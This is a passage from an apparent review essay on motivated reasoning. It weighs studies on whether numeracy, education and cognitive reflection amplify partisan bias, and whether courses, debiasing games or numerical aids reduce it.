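Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, who are philosophers, argue that even if the 2013 result was right, it wouldn't show what Kahan thought it did. He defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously fitting one's assessment of the facts to some goal other than the truth. In politics, this means giving evidence more or less weight than it deserves because of what it implies for one's group. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre find no one doing this in his four steps. If a numerate supporter of gun control dislikes her first impression, she works out the percentages correctly and accepts the result. If she likes it, she works out nothing, so there is no calculation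 for her to bias. They say she has "motivation to reason", which is different from motivated reasoning.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in Kahan's account, which says that numerate people stop at a welcome impression because nothing threatens them. Nothing threatens them in the skin cream table either, yet many of them do the calculation there, so something must discourage them when the subject is guns. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may be afraid of what they would find, much as someone might avoid a newspaper that usually criticises her party. Less numerate people can avoid calculating just as easily, so this would not be an ability specific to numerate people.

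The philosopher Neil Levy had proposed instead that capable people see that the correct answer threatens their view of the world, and so hold back from careful thought. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that he has the experiment backwards. When the correct answer is unwelcome, the first impression is pleasant, and a reader can discover the threat only by doing the calculation she is supposed to have avoided. Levy could be right about a reader who does the calculation, dislikes the answer and reports the wrong one instead, but Kahan's mechanism doesn't include such a reader.

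Much of this dispute is about a definition. In Kunda's account, wanting a particular conclusion can affect which rules of reasoning people call up, as well as how they weigh the evidence. A reader who does the division for unwelcome tables but only glances at welcome ones fits that description well, even if she never divides incorrectly. But Glüer-Pagin and Spectre are right that this is a milder fault than twisting figures she has understood. A reader who has merely stopped early should change her answer once somebody shows her the percentages, while one who is protecting the belief itself should start looking for something wrong with them.

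She may be unreasonable even if she has only stopped early. Some philosophers hold that a belief is unjustified when a person ignored evidence she could easily have obtained and should have looked for, and here she could have obtained it by doing two divisions. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note that this principle may be unnecessary, because comparing the largest numbers in a table is too unreliable to justify a belief.

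They don't claim to know what caused the numeracy effect, if there was one. Numerate people may also be better informed, for example, and so have stronger grounds for distrusting a surprising study. It is also unclear what caused the partisan gap that Stagnaro and colleagues found at every level of numeracy. Some people may have stopped thinking once they had a first impression they liked, and others may have answered out of loyalty. People's prior beliefs about each policy, as the researchers measured them, explain only a little of the gap, since allowing for them reduced it from 9.3 points to 8.1.

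## Surveys and belief-updating experiments

Attempts to repeat the gun ban experiment give little reason to think that numerate people are more biased than others. Yet in surveys, Americans who know more science or have more education often disagree more about politically disputed facts than other Americans do. Kahan took this as a sign that skilled people use their skill to defend what their group believes. Other researchers have looked for different explanations, and some have measured how much people's beliefs change when they receive new information.

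### Gaps that widen with education

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, analysed a January 2010 survey of 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered eight questions on basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and fourteen on numeracy. The researchers combined the science and numeracy answers into a single score.

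On average, people with higher scores worried very slightly less about the climate. They should have worried more if people were unworried because they didn't understand science. The researchers then divided people by their values. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept differences of rank and dislike government interference, rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and collective action, rated it at 7.4. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the individualists (−0.12).

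These correlations are small, and the camps disagreed widely at every level of skill. The researchers' regression implies that typical members of the two camps were about 4.7 points apart if their scores were low (one standard deviation below average) and 5.6 points apart if their scores were high. When the model allowed the effect of skill to differ between the camps, it explained 31 per cent of the variation in concern, up from 30 per cent.

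The gap over nuclear power also grew with skill, but here high scorers in both camps were less worried than low scorers. The gap widened because the difference between high and low scorers was larger among the individualists.

Kahan and colleagues explained the gun ban results with an early version of their account, in which people fit their beliefs to their group's values to keep their standing and to avoid dissonance. But the survey measured neither dissonance nor fear of losing friends. The researchers called the explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

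Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six topics, using the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. The table shows whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was clearly wider among people with more education, more training in science or higher scores on a science quiz.

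| Subject | People | More education | More science training | Higher quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | Not clearly |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Climate change | 141 | Not clearly | Wider | Wider |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | Not clearly | Not clearly | Not clearly |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | Not clearly | Not clearly | Not clearly |

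The gap between more and less religious people also widened with education on the first three subjects. Liberals and conservatives did not differ much over nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which have also been controversial, and their differences did not grow with education. The climate result comes from only 141 people, though it agrees with the larger 2012 survey.

### Other reasons for a wider gap

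Neither survey can show how people reason, because neither gave them evidence to judge. Educated people on opposite sides may simply have seen different information. Suppose two readers start undecided about a claim, and one sees only articles supporting it while the other sees only articles against it. Each article justifies multiplying the reader's odds in favour of that side by 1.5. After two articles each, they are 69 and 31 per cent sure of the claim, a gap of 38 points. After six each, they are 92 and 8 per cent sure, a gap of 84 points. They disagree more after six articles because they have read more, even though they gave every article the weight it deserved. They would be at fault only if they knew, or should have known, that their reading was one-sided.

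Educated people are also more likely to know what their side thinks. A Republican who has never heard her party's leaders mention stem cells can't follow them on the subject. Once she knows their position, she can adopt it because she trusts them, or give it in a survey to show which side she is on, without distorting any evidence.

Careless answers could have a similar effect. Suppose that 80 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans accept some finding, whatever their level of skill. If three in ten of the less skilled respondents accept or reject it at random, 71 per cent of the Democrats and 43 per cent of the Republicans in that group will appear to accept it. The gap in that group shrinks from 40 points to 28, so the skilled look more polarized only because they answered more carefully.

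Drummond and Fischhoff raise another possibility, that education makes people surer of themselves, so they may take more extreme positions without being any better at arguing for them. Unlike skill at defending beliefs, this overconfidence can explain why earlier researchers found that the gap also widens with how much people think they know, which may have little to do with what they actually know.

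### Seventeen disputed topics

Climate change and evolution may be unusual in dividing Americans by party. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2022), in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, asked Americans about seventeen topics, including vaccines, nuclear power, acupuncture and detox diets. A separate group had predicted that these topics would divide people politically, but Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most of them.

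The researchers surveyed two samples, of 691 and 1,018 people. Their measure of reasoning skill combined cognitive reflection, a questionnaire about willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence, and resistance to profound-sounding nonsense. They argued that if the theory of identity-protective cognition is correct, more skilled people should be more likely to accept a scientific claim in one party and more likely to reject it in the other. The table gives the correlations between skill and agreement with the scientific position for six of the topics.

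| Topic | Democrats, sample 1 | Republicans, sample 1 | Democrats, sample 2 | Republicans, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| The Big Bang | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Sexism and the pay gap | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Vaccines | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

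Reasoning skill was related to belief in clearly opposite directions for the two parties in only three of 34 tests, those on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang, all in the second sample. Analyzing each party separately gave 68 correlations. Higher skill was associated with more agreement with the scientific position in 40 of them and less agreement in six, while 22 showed no clear relationship. Three of those six involved the statement that some transgender people later return to their original gender, which Pennycook and colleagues say is literally true but could easily mislead.

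This is good evidence that skilled people in both parties generally hold more accurate beliefs about science. It is weaker evidence against amplification, because the test was strict: it required skill to correlate with belief in opposite directions in the two parties. Suppose that skill moves everyone towards the scientific position by 0.15 and also moves each party towards its own position by 0.15. On global warming, Democrats would show a correlation of 0.30 and Republicans a correlation of zero, much as they did in the first sample. Skill would have amplified partisanship, but the test would not have detected it.

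Pennycook and colleagues answer that a correlation near zero can have many causes. In their example, acupuncture, skill correlated with scepticism only among Democrats in one sample and only among Republicans in the other, although the parties didn't disagree about it. Their reply is fair for acupuncture, but five topics in their first sample were more than weakly tied to ideology: global warming, evolution, the Big Bang, biological sex and the pay gap. On each of these, in both samples, skill correlated with the scientific position more strongly in the party that already favoured it. This fits Drummond and Fischhoff's finding that education widens gaps mainly on issues that already divide people politically.

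*Understanding factual belief polarization* describes research in which government officials had more accurate beliefs than ordinary citizens but were more divided along party lines on some issues.

Pennycook and colleagues also ran two experiments on climate change, with 808 and 911 people in the analyses. Participants rated their agreement with six arguments, three on each side. People agreed more with their own party's arguments, and this preference was stronger among those who scored higher on cognitive reflection. On a 100-point scale, the preference was 25 points larger in the first experiment and 32 points larger in the second for someone with a perfect score than for someone who got every question wrong.

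Other participants were told to view the arguments "through a political lens". In the second experiment, this instruction cut the difference from 32 points to about 5, and the first experiment showed a similar but less certain drop. If reflective people were using their skill to protect their party's position, a reminder of politics should have strengthened the pattern. The result makes it hard to explain the ordinary ratings by political motives alone, but it doesn't rule out identity-protective cognition, because the instruction may have alerted reflective people to a bias that they then tried to suppress.

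### Measuring belief change against Bayes' rule

Surveys of beliefs and ratings of arguments don't show whether people have changed their minds by a reasonable amount. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) compared people's new beliefs with what Bayes' rule would require. They used sixteen statements from fact-checking websites, including one that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. Eight statements were favourable to Democrats and eight to Republicans, with four true and four false in each group.

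The calculation for one statement goes like this:

1. The participant says how likely the statement is to be true. Suppose she says 60 per cent, which is odds of 1.5 to 1.
2. She sees the word TRUE or FALSE, and knows that these signals are right two times in three. TRUE is twice as likely to appear if the statement is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 2. The ratio for FALSE is one half.
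3. The researchers multiply her odds by the ratio. After TRUE they should be 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. After FALSE they should be 0.75 to 1, or 43 per cent.
4. When she has been through all sixteen statements, she sees each again, with no reminder of the signal or her first answer, and gives a new estimate.
5. The researchers subtract the benchmark from her estimate. If she says 80 per cent after TRUE, she has gone 5 points too far.

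A signal was welcome if it supported a statement that favoured the participant's party or contradicted one that favoured the other party. Politically biased people would update their beliefs too much after welcome signals and too little after unwelcome ones. If reflective people did this more than others, the amplification claim would hold.

In the first experiment, with 492 people, those with higher cognitive reflection scores ended closer to the benchmark. Participants may not have believed that the signals were right exactly two times in three, so the researchers asked the 992 people in the second experiment to estimate the signals' accuracy. Someone who starts at 70 per cent should move to about 90 per cent after a TRUE signal if she thinks the signals are right 80 per cent of the time, but only to about 74 per cent if she thinks they are right 55 per cent of the time. People with higher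 reflection scores again ended closer to the benchmark, this time based on their own estimates.

Reflection was modestly related to distance from the benchmark, with a rank correlation of −0.20 in the first experiment and −0.18 in the second. When the researchers used the ratio of the estimate to the benchmark instead of the difference, the correlations shrank to −0.06 and −0.07, and the −0.06 could easily be due to chance.

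Compared with unreflective people, reflective people responded relatively more to welcome signals than to unwelcome ones. Without the Bayesian benchmark, this difference could have been mistaken for amplification. Suppose that Bayes' rule requires a move of 15 points after either kind of signal. Unreflective people move 12 points after a welcome signal and 18 after an unwelcome one, while reflective people move 15 after both. The groups differ only because unreflective people respond too little to welcome signals and too much to unwelcome ones. The results of the first experiment roughly followed this pattern. In the second, most people moved less than their benchmark required, but the most reflective fell short by about the same amount after both kinds of signal.

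Unreflective people seemed to be biased against their own party, which would be odd. Tappin and colleagues think the answer scale may be responsible. People tend to start out believing statements that favour their party, so careless second answers have more room to fall than to rise, while the reverse is true for unfavourable statements. Carelessness would then look like fairness to the other side. To check whether carelessness also explained the main result, the researchers repeated the first experiment with the signals hidden. Reflective people were no closer to the benchmark in that version, so they must have made better use of the signals when they could see them.

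That doesn't necessarily mean they were fairer. Participants had to remember sixteen signals, and reflective people may just have paid more attention. Asking people for a new estimate immediately after each signal would help separate attention from fairness.

A more serious limitation is that a one-word signal contains nothing to criticise, so participants could not scrutinise it selectively. The statements also concerned topics such as wages and insurance premiums, which are less entrenched than gun control. And the benchmark takes each person's starting belief as given, even if it came from earlier bias. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reflective people aren't more biased when they combine a simple signal with their existing beliefs, but much weaker evidence about how they treat a long report.

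### Party loyalty or prior belief

Tappin and colleagues also question experiments in which people judge the quality of information. In one that Kahan published in 2013, partisans rated how valid the cognitive reflection test was as a measure of open-minded thinking. People on the left rated it more valid if they had read that people who accept climate change do better on it, and people on the right if they had read that sceptics do better. The difference was largest among those who had done well on the test themselves.

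A Democrat told that climate sceptics excel at open-mindedness might have rated the test lower out of party loyalty, or because she already believed sceptics were closed-minded and so had a reason to doubt the test. Changing which party the information flatters also changes whether it fits what people already believe about the subject. Tappin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) that earlier studies often confounded these two influences.

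Suppose that two people, neither of them protecting a group, are 60 and 40 per cent sure of a claim, and both read a study that contradicts it. By the calculation used for the two nurses and the tablet trial, they should then think the study 77 and 82 per cent likely to be sound, a difference of 5 points. If they start out 90 and 10 per cent sure, the figures are 59 and 87 per cent, a difference of 28 points. Skilled partisans often hold firmer and more opposed beliefs to begin with, so an experiment of this design could find a larger difference among them even if loyalty had no effect on anyone.

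Pennycook and colleagues describe experiments on climate arguments that support this explanation. When researchers got people to deliberate more, people's ratings became more polarized, mainly because their prior beliefs had more influence. That could explain why reflective people showed strong preferences in the political lens experiments.

However, prior beliefs explained only a little of the partisan gap in the large 2022 repeat of the gun ban task. Even when a study controls for prior beliefs, it can't rule out the influence of party loyalty, because loyalty may have produced those beliefs. A Republican who doubts climate change because other Republicans do would be counted simply as having a prior belief.

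People can rate evidence harshly but take it into account. Tappin and colleagues point out that the women who doubted the research in Kunda's caffeine experiment still substantially raised their estimates of their own chance of getting the disease in question.

### Reflection, self-control and open-mindedness

In the newest test of reflection, *Mind over bias* (2026), Borghi, Tappin and colleagues collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people in the United Kingdom. They measured cognitive reflection and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. They tested inhibitory control with a go/no-go task, in which people respond to one signal as fast as they can but must not respond to another.

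Participants favoured messages that suited them on both political and non-political topics. On political topics, participants who reflected more probably showed less of this bias, though any relationship was likely small. The results were inconclusive on whether inhibitory control, the ability to suppress impulses, was related to this bias.

*Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), an earlier summary with the study's data, reported that reflection was 20 times more likely to be associated with less political bias than with more. If those are the only two possibilities, the probability that it is associated with less bias is about 95 per cent. Even a tiny relationship can have a fairly certain direction, so this figure doesn't measure how large the relationship is. The study is decent evidence against the amplification claim for cognitive reflection, but it gives less support to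 the idea that making people more reflective would do much to reduce their bias.

Other researchers have examined skills closer to judging evidence. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people read a scientific claim that somebody disputed. On average, they believed the claim less if the critic was an expert in the field or had no vested interest, but only people with greater scientific literacy took these facts into account. Such people may look stubborn when they dismiss one critic, but they are persuaded by a more credible one.

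*Contested science* found that a small group of participants polarized after reading evidence, while most did not. On climate change, 11.9 per cent became more extreme in their existing view, and on nanotechnology 8.8 per cent did. People with more insight into how they interpreted the evidence were less likely to polarize. A person could score well on numeracy and intelligence and still lack this insight.

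Open-mindedness may differ from them too. PsyPost reports a study by Stanovich of people who say they look for evidence against their beliefs and revise their opinions when they find it. They were more likely than others to reject most of the politically charged claims he put to them. One claim, which liberals tended to accept, was that prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students. However, people can reject sweeping claims without judging evidence fairly, and those who describe themselves as open-minded may overstate how open-minded they are.

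Results for one skill may not carry over to another. Tappin and colleagues expected their results to hold for other measures, because people who do well on the cognitive reflection test also tend to do well on tests of general ability. But *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* found a difference between the two in predicting hostility towards the other party. Such hostility is not the same as resistance to evidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about reflection also apply to intelligence.

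## Teaching or lending the skill

To test the training claim, researchers have to change people's reasoning skill, either by teaching them or by helping them with a particular task. In most such studies, people held fewer unfounded beliefs or made fewer errors afterwards. But few of these studies showed people new evidence against a belief they cared about.

### Objections that fit any opponent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, made a version of the training claim in his essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007). He thinks that learning about biases can make a person more stubborn, in roughly these steps:

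1. She learns a list of common errors, such as overconfidence.
2. Each error on the list is a criticism she can make of almost anyone.
3. The criticisms come to mind when she hears something she dislikes, and much less readily when she is judging her own conclusions.
4. She therefore rejects more of what she dislikes than she did before, and believes she has good reasons.

Yudkowsky calls an objection that works against any argument a "Fully General Counterargument". He once told his mother that when experts say they are 99 per cent sure, they are right only about 70 per cent of the time. He quickly added that she should be equally sceptical of herself, but she replied, "I'm going to use it all the time!"

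A true fact about bias can badly mislead a person who applies it to one side only. Suppose the woman with the herbal tablets gives them even odds of working. She hears from two equally good experts, one 99 per cent sure that the tablets work and the other 99 per cent sure that they don't. If she takes both at their word, the opinions cancel out and her odds stay at 1 to 1. She then learns that such experts are right only 70 per cent of the time, so each opinion should change her odds by a factor of 7/3 instead of 99. If she corrects both opinions for this, they still cancel out. If she corrects only the opinion she disagrees with, her odds become 99 ÷ 7/3, or about 42 to 1, and she is 98 per cent sure that the tablets work.

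Yudkowsky's evidence that this happens is thin. He cites Taber and Lodge's finding that politically knowledgeable students were more biased, but they did not teach the students anything, and knowing how Congress works is different from knowing about biases. The rest of his evidence is anecdotal. One man he describes learned about overconfidence, declared that experts can't be trusted, and then made a long and shaky forecast of his own. The man may have already distrusted experts and only learned a better way to say so.

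The danger may also depend on what people learn. In a later online discussion, *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a commenter could easily think of biases to accuse an opponent of, but struggled to imagine misusing mathematics in the same way. Anyone can call an opponent overconfident without checking, but a calculation may give a result that the person doing it doesn't want, although they can still choose when to calculate.

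In the earlier example of the four tablet trials, how far the reader's opinion drifted depended on her skill at finding flaws and on how unevenly she looked for them. A course that improves only her skill makes the drift larger, but one that also gets her to check both sides evenly can remove it. Yudkowsky tries to teach people to check evenly before teaching them to find flaws. He says he avoids mentioning overconfidence until he has warned them about the habit of attacking only what they dislike.

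### Courses on science and nonsense

Several universities teach critical thinking by having students examine claims about ghosts, aliens or miracle cures, and researchers have measured the students' beliefs before and after. In *Effect of Critical Thinking Education on Epistemically Unwarranted Beliefs in College Students*, Dyer and Hall (2018) followed three groups of students at California State University, Fresno, through one term: 203 in a course called "Science and Nonsense", 225 in research methods classes and 378 in unrelated introductory courses.

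Each week in Science and Nonsense, some students presented the best arguments of believers and critics on one topic, and the rest assessed the reasoning in writing. The course began with topics in which few students had a personal stake, such as Bigfoot, and ended with more sensitive ones, such as homeopathy and climate change denial.

At the start and end of term, students rated 37 claims that lack good evidence, from 1 (sure it is false) to 5 (sure it is true). The table shows the average ratings of the students who answered both times: 144 in Science and Nonsense, 165 in research methods and 196 in the other courses.

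| Type of claim | Science and Nonsense | Research methods | Other courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, such as homeopathy | 3.4 → 2.5 | 3.6 → 3.5 | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| Aliens, Bigfoot and similar | 2.5 → 1.7 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Religion, such as faith healing | 3.0 → 2.4 | 3.1 → 3.1 | 3.2 → 3.2 |
| Conspiracy theories | 2.0 → 1.7 | 2.1 → 2.0 | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| All 37 claims | 2.6 → 2.0 | 2.7 → 2.7 | 3.0 → 2.9 |

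Students in the Science and Nonsense class believed about eleven of the claims at the start and six at the end. Dyer and Hall report a d of 2.62 for the overall change, but scores fell by 0.6 points, which is only about as large as the normal spread of scores within the class. By the usual definition, d is roughly 0.9, which is still a large effect.

The woman's evening course, with its lessons on fair comparisons and study size, is more like the research methods classes than like Science and Nonsense. Students in those classes barely changed their beliefs about health. They evidently did not use what they had learned to rethink homeopathy, but they did not become surer of it either. Dyer and Hall conclude that students need practice applying the methods to particular doubtful claims.

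Students in Science and Nonsense also became more sceptical of claims their own teacher had not covered, by 0.49 points, compared with 0.81 for claims the teacher had covered. So they had learned more than a list of right answers, but they may have learned only that a strange claim on a questionnaire is probably false. The questionnaire also contained twelve true statements, including one about NASA's vehicles on Mars. A good course should lower belief only in the false claims, but Dyer and Hall don't report whether belief in the true ones fell too.

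Students with higher college-admission test scores held fewer of the beliefs to begin with, and their total fell after the course by about as much as everyone else's. On health claims they changed their minds more than others did (a correlation of 0.29). If skill mainly helped people defend their beliefs, these students should have been the hardest to persuade.

Dyer and Hall did not assign students to courses at random. People who sign up for a course called Science and Nonsense are probably more willing than most to give up some beliefs, and the group was more sceptical than the others at the start. More than a quarter of those who enrolled did not complete both questionnaires, and some of them may have left because they disliked seeing their beliefs attacked. Nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the end of term. Dyer and Hall also count how many students lowered their ratings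 but not how many raised them, so the class could have included a few people like those Yudkowsky describes.

It is also unclear how much the students cared about these beliefs. Dyer and Hall call health beliefs "central to identity", but their health category includes the idea that people use only 15 per cent of their brains, which few people would mind giving up. The religious claims are a better test, since about two-thirds of the class were Catholic or Protestant. Belief in faith healing, creationism and similar claims fell by 0.6 points, so some of those students must have given up a belief that mattered to them or their families.

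Wilson (2018), in *Reducing Pseudoscientific and Paranormal Beliefs in University Students*, found a similar fall in religious belief after a course in science and critical thinking that hardly mentioned religion. The study surveyed 313 students at the University of Nebraska at Omaha on the first and last days of the course. In one demonstration, the lecturer asked any ghost in the room to turn on a torch, which lit up, and then explained that its plastic casing had shrunk as it cooled and closed the circuit. Belief scores fell by 29 per cent for aliens, 24 per cent for alternative medicine and 17 per cent for religion, a category that covered belief in God, the Devil, the soul, and heaven and hell.

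Most people who believe in God care about that belief, so this would be impressive evidence if the course caused the change. But Wilson had no comparison group, and first-year students may lose some of their faith after leaving home whatever they study. Students who attended more lectures did not change their beliefs more than those who attended fewer, which is odd if the lectures were responsible. Wilson could not check whether the changes lasted, because rules protecting students' anonymity prevented a later survey.

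Other, smaller course studies had similar results. Anne McLaughlin and Alicia McGill taught critical thinking in a history course on famous frauds. According to IBTimes UK, 58 of their 117 students took that course and the rest took research methods. Belief in unfounded claims declined among the history students, according to an abstract published by NC State University. *Critical Thinking and Paranormal Belief in Self-Avowed Skeptics and Believers* (Rowan, Bensley and colleagues, 2017) tested students' reasoning as well as their beliefs. Students on the course became better at analysing arguments about psychology, and their paranormal beliefs declined. This makes it more plausible that reasoning contributed to the change, though students could also have improved their reasoning and separately copied their teacher's opinions. However, Skeptic, a magazine that might be expected to favour such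 courses, published a meta-analysis (a study combining the results of earlier ones) that referred to the "limited impact" of American college courses on paranormal belief.

Students may also tell a teacher what the teacher wants to hear. Dyer and Hall reduced this risk by having a researcher who taught none of the students collect the questionnaires, and by never showing teachers the answers. They add that earlier studies found similar results whether or not students gave their names. Anonymity may not remove the problem, though, because students who have spent a term writing criticisms of homeopathy know which answer the teacher wants.

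### Telling people to consider the opposite

A simple instruction may achieve some of what a course does. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) suggested that people often judge badly because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with what they believe. They ran two experiments with about 150 people in total, one on how people respond to new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They got some participants to consider the opposite and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both experiments.

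Telling people to be fair doesn't give them a method, and most people probably think they are being fair already. The woman with the tablets could consider the opposite by asking herself whether she would have minded the newspaper trial's small size if it had found a benefit. This would make her look for flaws on both sides, though it wouldn't make her any better at finding them. Perkins's interviewer did the same for students by pressing them for objections to their own views.

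The experiment on social issues is closer to the training claim than most of the course studies, because people usually already have opinions on social issues. But its participants had someone to remind them to consider the opposite, while the woman would have to remember by herself, when she least wanted to.

### A game for intelligence analysts

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single training session could have lasting effects. An American intelligence research agency paid for the work and picked six biases that it thought affected every kind of intelligence analysis. Participants either watched a half-hour video about three of them or played a computer game for about an hour. The game gave players practice and feedback on how biased their decisions had been.

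The researchers tested people before the training, straight after it, and again eight or twelve weeks later. The games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent at first and 24 per cent at the follow-up, while the videos reduced it by at least 19 per cent both times. People also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered.

One of the biases was confirmation bias, which here meant testing an idea only in ways likely to support it. In one of the game's exercises, a cake made with honey has turned out well, and the player has to find out whether the honey was the reason. The right test is to bake the cake again without honey, keeping everything else the same. Players have no strong opinion about the cake beforehand, so their improvement on such problems reveals little about how people treat evidence against beliefs they already hold.

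Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training with the same kind of game would affect a decision when nothing reminded people of the training. In the game, graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, played a detective searching for a missing neighbour. In a separate class they worked on a case about a motor-racing team that must either race and risk an expensive engine failure or withdraw at a known cost. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The potential rewards made racing look attractive, but students who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in cold weather.

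Some students happened to play the game before the class, and others were due to play it afterwards. Of the 182 who had already played, 58.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of the 108 who had not. That is a fall of 13 percentage points, or about a fifth, although the researchers' summary reports a 29 per cent reduction. The margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points, so the true effect could be small. Students who had played six or seven weeks earlier chose to race slightly more often than those who had played within the previous eleven days (63 against 57 per cent), but this could easily be due to chance.

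Students had picked their own sessions, and those who had already played also scored higher on cognitive reflection. Careful people may have signed up for earlier sessions, or the game may have made people more reflective. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked at the 50 students who played within a day before or after the class, who should have been more alike. Half of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 86 per cent of those who had not. This is evidence that the training worked, though 50 people give only a rough estimate.

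Two other results count against Yudkowsky's worry. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing when they explained their decisions, so they had not become better advocates for the tempting choice. They also had a smaller bias blind spot (d = 0.53). The game had taught them about the blind spot, so they may have known what to answer, but they had at least not come away thinking that only other people were biased.

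However, these students had nothing to defend. They had first met the racing team in that class, and withdrawing would not have embarrassed them in front of their families. None of the course or game studies both randomly assigned people to training and then gave them good evidence against beliefs they cared about. The studies also did not find that training made people more resistant to unwelcome evidence.

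### Help with reading one table

Researchers can also lend people a skill by doing part of the work for them. In the gun ban task, people have to realise that they need proportions from the table, then calculate and compare them. Help with the arithmetic should reduce bias if people favour their own side because the arithmetic is hard, but it should make little difference if they are determined to reach their own side's answer.

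Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, replaced the table with number lines, which teachers use to explain fractions to children. They drew each group of cities as a line of the same length, with the share where crime had risen in red and the share where it had fallen in green, so that a reader could compare the proportions by eye. They gave either the lines or a table to 1,000 Americans recruited online. Both formats showed the original figures, labelled as results for a gun ban or a skin cream.

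People were right 56 per cent of the time with the lines and 43 per cent with the table. The researchers' summary reports 75 per cent greater accuracy, but that is the increase in the odds of a correct answer. The lines helped about as much with the gun ban as with the skin cream. They also helped about as much with unwelcome figures as with welcome ones, so they made people more accurate but no less biased.

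As in most repeats of the 2013 experiment, numeracy did not clearly widen the gap between political camps. Yu and Opfer had also asked people beforehand what effect they expected a gun ban or the skin cream to have, and an unplanned analysis used those expectations instead of politics. Numerate people were more accurate than others when the figures matched their expectations and less accurate than others when they did not. The lines did not weaken this pattern. It resembles the amplification claim, but it also appeared for the skin cream, where people had no group to please.

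Other features of the data make this result hard to trust. With the skin cream, people were right 61 per cent of the time when the figures contradicted their expectations and only 37 per cent when the figures agreed with them, which is the reverse of ordinary bias. Political outlook was also only weakly related to opinions about gun bans (a correlation of 0.24), which is surprising in an American sample. Some participants may have answered carelessly.

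Gustafsson and colleagues had more success in reducing bias. They gave British adults a table about whether more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or reduced support for Islamic extremism. Participants answered first without help and later with help, using the same table. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale covering attitudes such as support for tradition and for harsher punishment of crime.

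In the first experiment (974 participants), the help was a paragraph that worked through the calculation. It improved accuracy, but people still tended to do better when the answer suited their outlook, and any fall in this bias could easily have been due to chance. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't read the paragraph properly. In the second experiment (1,004 participants), the researchers put the percentages in the table itself.

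| Share answering correctly | Without help | With percentages |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, welcome answer (extremism rose) | 64% | 64% |
| High scorers, unwelcome answer (extremism fell) | 31% | 62% |
| Low scorers, welcome answer (extremism fell) | 66% | 87% |
| Low scorers, unwelcome answer (extremism rose) | 47% | 74% |

The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers fell from 33 points to 2 among high scorers and from 19 to 13 among low scorers. Only 171 people with high or low scores saw the prayer-room table, so each figure comes from about forty people. The experiment also had no group that saw the table twice without help, and a second look alone may have improved some answers. But high scorers improved only when the answer was unwelcome, which practice alone would not explain.

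These results suggest that many of the biased answers came from people who had stopped at a convenient first impression, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre proposed for the gun ban. If these people had been determined to protect their opinion of prayer rooms, they could have ignored the percentages as easily as they seem to have ignored the paragraph. The number lines may have failed to reduce bias because nearly half the people who saw them still got the answer wrong, and many could have been guessing.

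Lending a skill differs slightly from teaching it. Someone who can work out percentages may do so only when she dislikes her first impression, but if the table already includes them, she sees them whichever side they favour. She can then no longer scrutinise the arithmetic selectively, but she can still find fault with the study. Participants had only to say what the figures showed, not whether they believed them. The woman with the tablets could read a trial's percentages correctly, agree that they showed no benefit, and then question who had funded the trial.

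## Corrections and tailored counter-arguments

A plain statement that a belief is false leaves less room for honest disagreement than mixed studies or tables of figures do. In 2005 and 2006, two political scientists found that some corrections made people believe a false claim more strongly, which they called the backfire effect. Later researchers have rarely seen it. More recent experiments with conspiracy believers suggest that specific answers to a person's own reasons can weaken even a firm belief, though most believers do not give it up.

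### Corrections that backfired

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest realistic news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some versions of each article also corrected the claim. In autumn 2005, 130 students read about a speech in which President George W. Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. The correction cited an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

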